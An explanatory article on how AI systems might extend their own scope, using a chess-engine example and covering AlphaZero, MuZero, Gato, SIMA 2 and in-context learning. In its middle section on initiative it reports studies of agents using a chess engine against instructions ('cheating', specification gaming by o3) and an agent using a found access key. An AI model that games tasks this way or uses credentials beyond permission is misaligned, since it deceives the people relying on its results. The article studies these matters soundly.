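# Can AI systems extend their own scope? From mastering a fixed domain to acquiring new capabilities

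## What it means for a system to extend its own scope

The scope of an AI system is the set of tasks it can do with its present abilities and means. A scope is fixed when only the system's developers or users can widen it. A system extends its own scope when it becomes able to do a new task through steps it chose itself. For example, a user might ask a language model, a program that produces text, to win a game of chess against a strong opponent. The model plays chess badly, but it could install a chess engine, a program that only plays and analyses chess. Chess engines are free to download and play better than any human. There is no single answer to whether AI systems do this, because installing an engine takes several different abilities, and a person can supply any of them instead of the system.

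AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, reached superhuman strength at a few board games. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write, translate and answer questions. Each did well within a scope that its makers had fixed, and neither extended it. Given a chess position, GPT-3 returned more text. It could not fetch a chess engine, because nothing connected its text to the controls of a computer. For several years, according to the United Nations University, people used AI through a chat window, where they typed and the model responded. The systems of 2026 can run commands, download files and write programs. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes them taking on work that ranges from repairing software to completing professional assignments.

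### The machinery

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights, so a network can lose ten thousand chess games in use without improving. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training that does not need a desired output for each example, the network acts, a program scores the outcome with a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

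A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. It can play chess only because chess players write their moves down. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) records a game in which GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, played by predicting short strings such as "e2e4". Nobody had told it that the strings stood for moves on a board, yet it held its own against a casual human player for most of the game before losing. A model's context is the text available to it while it answers, such as the user's request, the moves so far, and perhaps a page of instructions. Anything the model works out in its context is lost when the context ends, unless something saves it.

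An agent is a model running in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again. It acts by calling tools, which are programs outside the model. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models at chess using a set-up about as simple as an agent can be. The model could take three actions: show the board, list the legal moves or make a move. It wrote the name of an action, and the scaffold carried out the action and added the result to the context.

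Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, define an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold (instructions, memory, tools and control logic). They use a separate symbol, X, for the working state of the current task, which the agent usually discards when the task ends. A lasting extension therefore has to change θ or Σ.

### The chess engine in five steps

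Language models play chess better than they used to. ChessBenchLLM, a public ranking, rates them on the scale of the online chess site Lichess. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 2243, the level of a strong club player, though it had played only 13 games. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was rated 378 at its high setting, below the 400 of a program that picks its moves at random. Chess engines are still stronger than any of these models. *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024) notes that engines play significantly better than the strongest human players, so every language model on the list needs help against a strong enough opponent.

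Getting that help takes five steps: noticing the gap, deciding to close it, obtaining the means, checking that they work, and keeping them. ("Noticing" and "deciding" describe what the system does. They carry no claim about experience.)

To notice the gap, the system needs some sign that its play falls short, and the most obvious signs are misleading. Under the rules of ChessBenchLLM, a model that makes an illegal move gets a warning and one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. GPT-5.5 at the setting just mentioned made a legal move at the first attempt 97.2 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 did so 98.2 per cent of the time, yet their ratings were almost 1,500 points apart. An agent that watched only for warnings would miss the problem. The system also has to find the right cause. When Kolasani and colleagues had models play against an opponent that moved at random, those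 without special training in reasoning lost 71.9 per cent of their games through failures to follow the instructions, such as never naming a valid action. A chess engine supplies better moves, but it does not help a model that cannot submit a move in the required form. A person can do both the noticing and the diagnosis for the system by telling it that it is losing because it plays badly.

A system deciding whether to extend its scope has to judge whether the extension is worth the resources it takes and whether it is permitted. An instruction to "win a game" could mean winning by any honest means, or it could mean showing how well the system itself plays. Sometimes people settle this beforehand. In a 2025 contest between language models, reported by the news site Chessdom, the organisers allowed only text input and no tools, so no entrant could extend its scope by using a chess engine.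 OpenAI's o3 won with an estimated rating of 1686.

To obtain the engine, an agent must know that it exists, have access to a network, and have permission to install software. It must also choose a build. Stockfish's *Download and usage*, the instructions for the best-known free engine, lists eight for different processors, from fast ones that need recent chips to a slow one that runs on any 64-bit machine. The instructions recommend only the official releases, because the project cannot vouch for the safety of copies from third parties. An agent that takes the first search result may therefore get an unsafe program. Stockfish also comes without a graphical board, which a human player must install separately. An agent doesn't need one, since the engine takes positions and returns moves as text, but it does need a few lines of code to connect it to the engine. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini wrote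 a small program to connect a language model to chess engines so that he could measure how well it played. An agent that can write and run code can make this connection itself.

A system that is weak at chess cannot tell by looking whether a move is brilliant or a blunder, so it needs a standard outside its own judgement to check a newly installed engine. One option is Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of a hundred new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best language model solved fewer than 40 per cent of them, and the two best of five human players solved 75 per cent of a sample of twenty. The engine should do far better. But Stockfish supplied the answer key, so a high score from Stockfish would show that the copy works and very little about its strength. A few games against an opponent of known rating would be a fairer test. The user may well run this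 test unintentionally, by looking at who won.

An agent keeps the ability only if it can use the engine again in later tasks. If the scaffold gives the agent a clean machine for every task, the engine is deleted when the game ends. If the machine persists, the file stays, but the agent that starts work next week has an empty context with no record of the file. It needs a stored skill, meaning instructions or code that an agent saves and can reuse in later tasks. Ren and colleagues count among skills those that work "in the manner of an installer", which the agent applies once for the lasting change they make. A user can also provide the stored skill by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions.

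A system's scope includes only the means it already has. Its power to get more is a separate matter, much as the AI researcher François Chollet separates skill from the acquisition of skill. For example, an agent with a network connection and permission to install software can get the chess engine Stockfish whenever a game calls for it. If that were enough to say the agent already plays excellent chess, self-extension would disappear by definition, because the better a system was at acquiring abilities, the larger its scope would be from the start and the less it could add. The line is not perfectly sharp, and an engine that sits unused in a folder on the agent's own machine falls somewhere near it, since most of the work of obtaining it is already done.

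### Borrowing, building and learning

Installing Stockfish widens a model's scope with someone else's tool. It takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but the model itself gets no better at chess. Queen, a model of four billion weights that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, shows how weak a language model can be without such help. The researchers joined a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and trained the language model to turn what that network computes into moves and explanations. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the engine's network alone rates 2987 on Elo, the standard chess scale, and Queen 2697. Without the engine's network, the language model rates 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. Queen is not a case of self-extension, because people joined the two parts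 and trained the model, but the ratings show that its playing strength depends on the engine's network.

An agent could instead write its own chess engine, with a routine that looks ahead through possible moves and a rule for scoring the positions it reaches. This takes more work, because the agent must design, debug and test the program. For chess the effort makes little sense, since the result would have to compete with engines that people have improved for years. Building a tool is worthwhile when no one has made it yet, or when the agent may run code but not download any. Like a downloaded engine, one the agent wrote remains usable as long as the file and some record of it survive. The agent also has the source code and knows what each part is for, which makes the engine easier to change.

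Learning the skill itself means changing the model's weights. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network to play chess using scores from Stockfish, which spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in a position. AlphaZero learned without a teacher, by playing itself millions of times, according to *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022). Both methods require a lot of data and computing, as well as access to the weights, which an agent in ordinary use seldom has. In return, the model has the ability wherever it runs, so one that had learned chess this way could have entered the contest that banned tools.

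Ren and colleagues draw the same contrast for agents in general. Changes to the weights are slow and expensive but stable, while changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to undo. For the user who wants to win one game, a training run would be the wrong choice. Changing the weights may make more sense if the agent must play on many machines where it can't install anything.

### Told, unasked, and without a task

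Two agents may both end up with Stockfish installed but differ greatly in how much of the initiative was theirs. An agent shows the least independence when a user tells it to install Stockfish and use it to win. The agent still has to obtain the engine, and should check it, but the user has already noticed what the agent lacks and decided what to do about it.

At the next degree, the agent acquires an ability that nobody mentioned because it needs that ability to finish a task. One real example is OpenClaw, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *Fortune* as an open-source agent that acts as a kind of digital employee. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, sent a voice message to an early version, which he had not built to handle voice. The agent replied anyway. According to an account of an interview with him on Stellar Moments, it had received a file with no extension and identified the audio format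 from the opening bytes. It converted the file, found that the usual speech-recognition program was missing, and instead sent the audio to OpenAI's transcription service, using an access key it had found on the machine. The agent noticed that it lacked an ability, decided to acquire it and put together the means without instruction, although Steinberger said he had left the key there for exactly that purpose. Unless the agent saved the procedure, it would have to work it out again for the next voice message.

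At the highest degree, a system extends its scope without being given a task. Suppose an agent with no outstanding request finds a record of chess games it lost and installs a chess engine in case someone later asks it to play. The practical steps are no harder than before, but no assignment gives the agent a reason to take them.

None of these degrees measures ability, though the two are easy to confuse. A system's ability to extend its scope shows in what happens when it tries, but whether it does so unasked also depends on what it takes its task to be. Phan and colleagues demonstrated this difference by repeating a chess test in which the agent had access to an engine, and they counted any use of it during the game as cheating. In the original wording, the test was meant to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games and Claude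 Fable 5.1 in 6 of 20. When the researchers changed one sentence so that the test concerned chess ability "with other players", Astra's count fell to 3 and Fable's to none. The models and the engine were the same, so the change cannot have affected what the agents were able to do. Phan and colleagues suggest that the original wording left the agents unsure what was expected of them, since no agent can beat a top engine by its own play.

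The test mainly shows whether an agent decides to use an engine, because the researchers had already installed it. Twenty games per condition is a small sample, but it is enough to show that an agent's failure to use the engine reveals little about its ability. The agent may be unable to use the engine, or it may have correctly understood that it was supposed to play for itself. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues found a similar split among older models told to win against a chess engine. Some, including o3, often abandoned normal play without any prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work, so someone who had given them only the plain request could easily have attributed the difference to ability.

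## How AlphaZero masters a game and what keeps it inside the game

AlphaZero learns a two-player board game by playing against itself. DeepMind applied it to chess, Go and shogi. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The program combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented the method. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported longer matches against the same kinds of opponent.

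AlphaZero starts from random weights and trains without human games, so it learns all of its skill at good play on its own. Its scope is nonetheless fixed by the parts of the program that do not learn.

### From a position to a move

The network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

Here f is the network and θ its weights. The list p contains a probability for every possible move, and v is an estimate of the final result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

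For chess, the input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Fourteen grids describe each position. Six show where the player's pieces of each type stand, six do the same for the opponent, and two mark repetitions. The stack holds the last eight positions, which makes 112 grids. The other seven give the player's colour, the move number, both sides' castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which matters because the game is drawn after fifty such moves.

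The network's first judgement is fast and often wrong, so AlphaZero improves on it with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of positions that could follow from the present one. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the value to update its figures for every move on the path. On the way down, the search always takes the move a with the highest total of

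Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a. P(s, a) is the probability the network assigned to the move. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have taken the move, and N(s) counts those that have passed through position s. U is therefore a bonus for moves that the network rated as probable and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every try. The factor C(s) sets the size of the bonus. Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, gives it as log((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25, which starts at about 1.25 and rises only to 1.29 after 800 simulations. Straka adds that DeepMind published no experiments supporting the two constants.

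As an example with invented numbers, suppose a position has three legal moves and 16 simulations have passed through it. The square root of 16 is 4, so AlphaZero's formula gives move C a bonus of 1.25 × 0.10 × 4 / (1 + 1) = 0.25.

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
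| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The search takes C, even though the network gave it the lowest probability, because its one trial went well. Suppose the simulation then reaches a new position that the network values at −0.50 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The average for C falls to (0.30 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.10 and its total to 0.07. The next simulation goes to A, which now has the highest total, 0.48.

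During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. It then computed a new list of probabilities, π, in which each move's probability was its share of the visits. According to Straka, AlphaZero picked the first 30 moves of a training game at random using these probabilities, so that the games differed, and afterwards played the most visited move.

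### Learning from its own games

When a game ends, the program scores it by the rules as z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game is now a training example, with the search's probabilities and the final result as the answers that the network should have given. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how far the estimate v was from the result. If v was 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and if the player won, it is 0.64. The second term compares the network's probabilities p with the search's probabilities π. The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. This term is smallest when p equals π, so training pushes the network to output immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The last term is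 the sum of the squared weights times a small constant c, and it discourages extreme weights.

A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from. This loop does part of what self-extension requires. It finds stronger moves without anyone demonstrating them, uses game results to correct its errors, and stores the improvement in the network's weights. But a person must first choose the game. The loop would also keep running on a game the network already played as well as it could, because no part of the program checks whether more training is worthwhile or whether the time would be better spent on another game.

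### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues list the game knowledge they built into AlphaZero. The largest item is the rules, which the search uses to work out which position follows a move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The researchers also designed the grids that describe the board and the list of possible moves. They used the typical number of legal moves in each game to set the amount of random noise that makes the search try unusual moves, and they cut off very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. They also chose the reward, and AlphaZero plays to win because they set a win at +1.

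People also supplied the computers. In the 2018 experiments, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, generated the games, and 16 newer ones trained the network. One of those 5,000 chips would need about five years to generate the chess games that all of them generated in nine hours. An agent learning a game by this method would need hardware on that scale or much more time. People decided to build a chess player, started the training and stopped it after 700,000 steps.

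The list of possible moves matters most for the question of scope because it fixes everything AlphaZero can do. For chess, the list has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 entries, which combine the 64 squares a piece can start from with 73 ways it can leave. Of those 73 ways, 56 are moves in a straight line (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight are knight's moves, and nine are for a pawn that reaches the last row and becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen.

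Every entry names a square and a way of moving the piece on it. None means "get another program", "look up this opening" or "ask for help". Some entries, such as seven squares forward from the last row, never describe a real move. Training could never give these entries a use, because the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest.

AlphaZero therefore cannot consider or reject downloading Stockfish, because it cannot represent that choice. Its failure to download a chess engine is no evidence of what it would do if it could. The network does produce something like a sign of a gap, since a value v close to −1 predicts a loss. But the program uses these values only to choose chess moves, to train the network on chess and, in matches, to resign games that look lost.

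### One method, three players

The 2018 experiments compared AlphaZero with the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo, and with two earlier DeepMind systems for Go.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 17 grids of 19 × 19 |
| Entries in the move list | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| First passed | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours |
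| Final match | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish | won 91.2% of games against Elmo | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The 2017 paper reports 34 hours of training for Go, while the 13 days and the match results come from later experiments. Most of the chess games were draws, but the result does not seem to depend on one favourable set of conditions. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, from a range of common openings, and when Stockfish had a strong book of prepared openings. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in these games, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

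Each column of the table describes a different player, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights. They used the same algorithm and network design for every game and changed only two settings, the exploration noise and the schedule that controls how quickly the weights change. Although the learning method was general, each trained player was limited to its own game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, which if anything understates the limitation. The chess network takes 119 grids as input, while the Go encoding has 17, and the chess network's outputs all describe moving a piece from one square to another, which never happens in Go.

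To add Go, DeepMind had to supply another set of rules and another encoding, and train another network. This did not change the chess network. People widened the scope of the AlphaZero project by adding networks, but each network still played only one game. Silver and colleagues saw their results as a step towards "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game". Even that system would not extend its own scope if people had to supply each game.

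### MuZero learns without the rules

DeepMind soon removed one item from the list, the built-in copy of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does. It learns three functions. The first, h, turns observations, such as the board or recent video game frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third, f, takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

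The search runs on these predictions. When AlphaZero considers a knight move, a simulator built on the rules of chess produces the resulting position. For the same move, MuZero produces a new hidden state, which need not resemble a chessboard. MuZero is trained only to make the policies, values and rewards it predicts from that state match those later produced by the search and the game. Its search can continue past checkmate because it receives no signal that the game has ended, so the network has to learn that the value no longer changes.

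MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. It also learned 57 games for the Atari, an early home video game console. On a scale that puts human testers at 100 per cent, its median score was 2,041 per cent. The chess, shogi and Go results matter more here because they show that a system can plan at a superhuman level without anyone writing the rules into its search.

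However, MuZero learns "without the rules" only in a limited sense. Before each real move, the game still provides the list of legal moves, and it also enforces the rules and reports the score. A person who wants MuZero to learn a game must therefore still connect it to a working copy. MuZero is also still given a list of possible actions, which has 18 entries on the Atari. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero learned its own model of each game, but it did not choose the games. The researchers chose the three board games and took the 57 video games from a collection that AI researchers commonly use for comparison.

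### Gato puts many tasks in one network

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Generalist Agent* that MuZero still used different weights for different board games. Their own system, Gato, also from DeepMind, is a single network that uses the same 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It can do this because it converts words, patches of images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints into tokens, which are items in a single sequence, and learns to predict which token comes next. The earlier tokens, which often come from a demonstration of the task, determine whether the next one should be a word or a button press.

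Gato trained on 604 control tasks and reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of them, which is impressive for a network small enough to control a real robot in real time. However, it learned by imitating recordings of the experts, which were mostly AI agents that had already learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. Somebody had to choose each task, train a specialist for it and record the specialist's behavior before Gato could learn it. The breadth also weakened Gato's Atari play. It reached average human scores or better on 23 Atari games, whereas a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44.

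Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data to test Gato outside the 604 tasks. Ideally, Gato would have learned each new task from a demonstration in its context, but the context held only 1,024 tokens, too few for a useful demonstration. The researchers instead trained the weights further on examples of each task. Earlier training on other tasks helped with three of the four. On the fourth, the Atari game *Boxing*, a network that started from random weights did better than any version with earlier training. The researchers suspect that *Boxing* looks too different from the rest of the data.

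The robot arm shows more clearly how much work a new task took. Gato had learned to put a red block on a blue one. To teach it to put a blue block on a green one, people steered the arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and then trained the network on them. Gato then succeeded 60 per cent of the time, while a network without its earlier training succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's breadth made new tasks much easier to add, but people noticed that a task was missing, chose to add it and provided the examples.

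Gato also differs from AlphaZero in that its tokens include words. It could in principle write "install a chess engine", but as with GPT-3, nothing would carry out the request.

### Agents with a keyboard and mouse

Newer game-playing agents have a much broader set of actions. Many of them see the screen and operate a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes one such agent from Google DeepMind, built on a Gemini language model. The agent receives only video frames and an instruction, such as "go to the campfire", and it can press 96 keys, click and move the mouse. A person with the same keyboard and mouse could leave the game, open a browser and download Stockfish. SIMA 2 stays inside the game because its keystrokes go to the game and because of what it has learned to do with them.

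SIMA 2's learning again began with people. Without this training, the Gemini models could not play well, and two of them completed only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the tasks in the team's automatic tests across ten training environments. SIMA 2 learned mainly from recordings of paid participants, who either described afterwards what they had done or followed a partner's live instructions as they played. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks, most of which participants had suggested. SIMA 2 came close to human performance in the games it had trained on. In *Minecraft*, which it had not trained on, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

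The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rightly treats such transfer to an unseen game as a separate test from playing many games with one set of weights, which Gato could already do. Other agents have since done both. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In games it had not seen, it succeeded at up to 52 per cent more tasks than models trained from scratch. Its range of tasks depended on which games people had recorded and put online, and which of those recordings the researchers used. *Apprentice* (2026) trains one agent for several games using expert programs that demonstrate play and judge individual steps. *GTAGym* (2026) takes its tasks from the missions of a commercial game, so the researchers chose from tasks the game's designers had already selected.

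Transfer of this kind means that an agent's scope was already wider than its list of training games, not that the agent widened it. SIMA 2 comes closer to widening its own scope in an experiment where the SIMA Team put it into *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on, and gave it no human demonstrations. A second Gemini model, the task setter, proposed tasks based on the current state of the game. A third model watched video of SIMA 2's attempts and scored each from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. *Player-1* (2026) mentions related methods that generate or adapt whole training environments to suit an agent's weaknesses.

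The team first tried the scoring and training on a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of them, but after several rounds it succeeded at all of them, with an average score above that of experienced human players. The comparison with people should be treated with caution, because the model that awarded the final scores had also awarded the scores SIMA 2 trained on, and an agent can learn to score well with a particular model. In the second part of the experiment, the task setter chose what to practise. SIMA 2 learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu, and when the researchers then guided it through the game by hand, it built a shelter within an hour. The original SIMA 2 had not got nearly as far. This result is more convincing because whether the shelter stands in the game does not depend on a model's scoring.

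Here the software does several things that people did for AlphaZero and Gato. The task setter received the results of earlier tests, so it could detect that crafting was weak and assign more practice. Whether this counts as SIMA 2 detecting its own weakness depends on which models are considered part of the system. SIMA 2 by itself still did what another program assigned. If the system includes all three models, it detected a weakness, selected it for practice, generated the practice, checked the results and kept what it learned in its weights.

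But the researchers had chosen the game, *ASKA*, set up the training, and instructed the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. They had also adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences. Within those limits, the software chose the next task, but the task setter could propose only tasks within the game.

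## How language models take on new tasks without being retrained

Gato's designers had hoped to teach it new tasks through demonstrations in its context, but the context was too short to hold a useful one. Language models can take on new tasks through their context. A user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempts it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. How far it widens a model's scope depends on whether the examples teach the model something it could not do before or only indicate which of its existing abilities the user wants.

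### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer takes one run per token.

The network acquires its abilities by practising this prediction on existing text. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training reduces the loss

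L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where the sum runs over every position t, and p is the probability that the network with weights θ gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to translation or arithmetic. But some texts contain an English sentence followed by its French version, and a network that can translate will predict the French words better.

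After training, a user can draw on this with a prompt such as:

```
cheese = fromage
house = maison
bread =
```

On its own, "bread =" could continue with a definition, a price or a piece of computer code. The two completed examples make a French word much more likely, and "pain" should be the most likely. The examples don't change the model's weights.

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) mentions a hypothesis that treats this as an implicit form of Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating probabilities on new evidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten lists of this kind pair a word with a related English word, and one in ten pair it with its French translation. Suppose also that a line like "cheese = fromage" has a probability of 0.5 in a French list and 0.01 in an English one. After one such line, the probability that the list is French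 rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85,

and after a second it is above 0.99. The network need not carry out this sum, as long as its predictions shift in much the same way. On this account, the examples teach the model no French. They only make it likelier that French is what comes next.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that training on text was bound to produce this behaviour. Training text comes from many sources, but a single document usually comes from only one. A network that can use the opening lines to distinguish a recipe from a contract will predict the rest better, so training favours networks that adapt to their context. Riechers and colleagues also show that a model's in-context performance on any task depends mathematically on the collection of tasks in its training data.

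### GPT-3 and its sums

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how far this could go with GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60 per cent of the training mix was filtered text from a general web crawl, 22 per cent came from a smaller set of web pages, 16 per cent from books and 3 per cent from English Wikipedia.

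Researchers at the time usually collected thousands of examples of a task and trained the model further on them. Brown and colleagues instead kept the model's weights fixed and compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction. A one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as would fit in the model's context window, typically between 10 and 100.

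The arithmetic tests used 2,000 random problems of each kind, written as ordinary questions. With several examples in the context, GPT-3 scored as follows.

| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
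| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | 21.3% |

GPT-3 had at best learned part of the method for addition, since someone who has mastered carrying can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as three-digit ones. It had not simply memorised the answers, though. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems, they found only 17, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers looked like a forgotten carry. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' accuracy at arithmetic closely followed how often the numbers appeared in text. For example, GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321 but failed on less familiar numbers half as long. It struggled partly because its vocabulary split long numbers at unpredictable points.

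GPT-3's weights did not change during these tests, so it retained nothing from a hundred worked sums once the context ended. Its context was fixed at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, which limited how much anyone could show it. It could output only text, so it had no way to pass a calculation to the computers it ran on, which could multiply two-digit numbers without error.

### Learning a task or recognising it

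Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples it was given or recognised patterns from its training. Some of their results point clearly to recognition. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4 per cent correctly with no examples and 41.5 per cent with many. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they can hardly have supplied the missing facts. Those facts must already have been in the model's weights, and the examples helped it produce them in the expected form.

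In another test, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 per cent with one and 86.4 per cent with several. A passage can often continue in many sensible ways, but according to Brown and colleagues, the examples let the model infer that the answer should be exactly one word. One example seems to have been too few for the model to infer this.

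The blogger nost generalizes from results like these in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), pointing out that a few-shot score depends both on whether the model can tell what the user wants and on whether it can do it. People tend to read the score as a measure of ability alone. nost also describes experiments by another writer, janus, in which further examples brought no improvement once the prompt stated the task clearly enough. If examples taught the task, more of them should have kept helping. nost published the post as an unfinished draft and no longer stood by all of it, but this objection applies to any test that compares prompts of different clarity.

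The best evidence for learning in the GPT-3 experiments comes from artificial word puzzles, which Brown and colleagues thought were unlikely to appear in the training data.

| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between the letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

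GPT-3 could barely do the first two puzzles from the instruction alone, so the examples made a large difference. But people write words with odd symbols between the letters online, so the model may have been drawing on similar text from its training. The backwards words show the limits more clearly, because even a hundred examples of a clear rule barely helped GPT-3. The context could not supply the ability it lacked for that task.

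Nobody can easily check whether a task is new to a commercial model, so researchers have trained small networks from scratch on tasks of their own making. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses linear functions, which multiply each input by its own fixed number and add up the results. If the context shows that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2, the function must multiply the first input by 3 and the second by −2, so (2, 1) gives 4. A network can get this right by working out the two multipliers from the examples, or by using the closest match among the functions it trained on.

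Goddard and colleagues varied both the number and the diversity of the training functions. Networks trained on similar functions found a specialised solution that worked only for functions of that sort. As diversity increased, the networks switched to a solution that worked for every function in the space, including kinds absent from training. Selecting a stored task does not easily explain this result, because the networks had never stored those functions and had instead learned a method for finding a function from examples.

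A similar result comes from bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment that tested a network on problems where the best machines were the opposite of those in training. The network improved as its context filled with the results of its own choices, although its weights were frozen. If it had only memorised which machines paid in training, it would have kept doing badly.

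A correct answer to a language problem seldom shows how the model reached it. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) introduces a test that distinguishes copying an example from combining rules. Suppose a prompt defines the endings "-ti" (one), "-ka" (many), "-mo" (small) and "-su" (large), and gives the examples "daxtimo" (one small dax), "wugtisu" (one large wug) and "blickkamo" (many small blicks). The model must then give the word for many large feps. A model that copies the endings of a similar example will answer "fepkamo" or "feptisu", and only a model that combines the rules for "many" and "large" will answer "fepkasu". The endings change with every prompt, so a model cannot pass by learning them in training.

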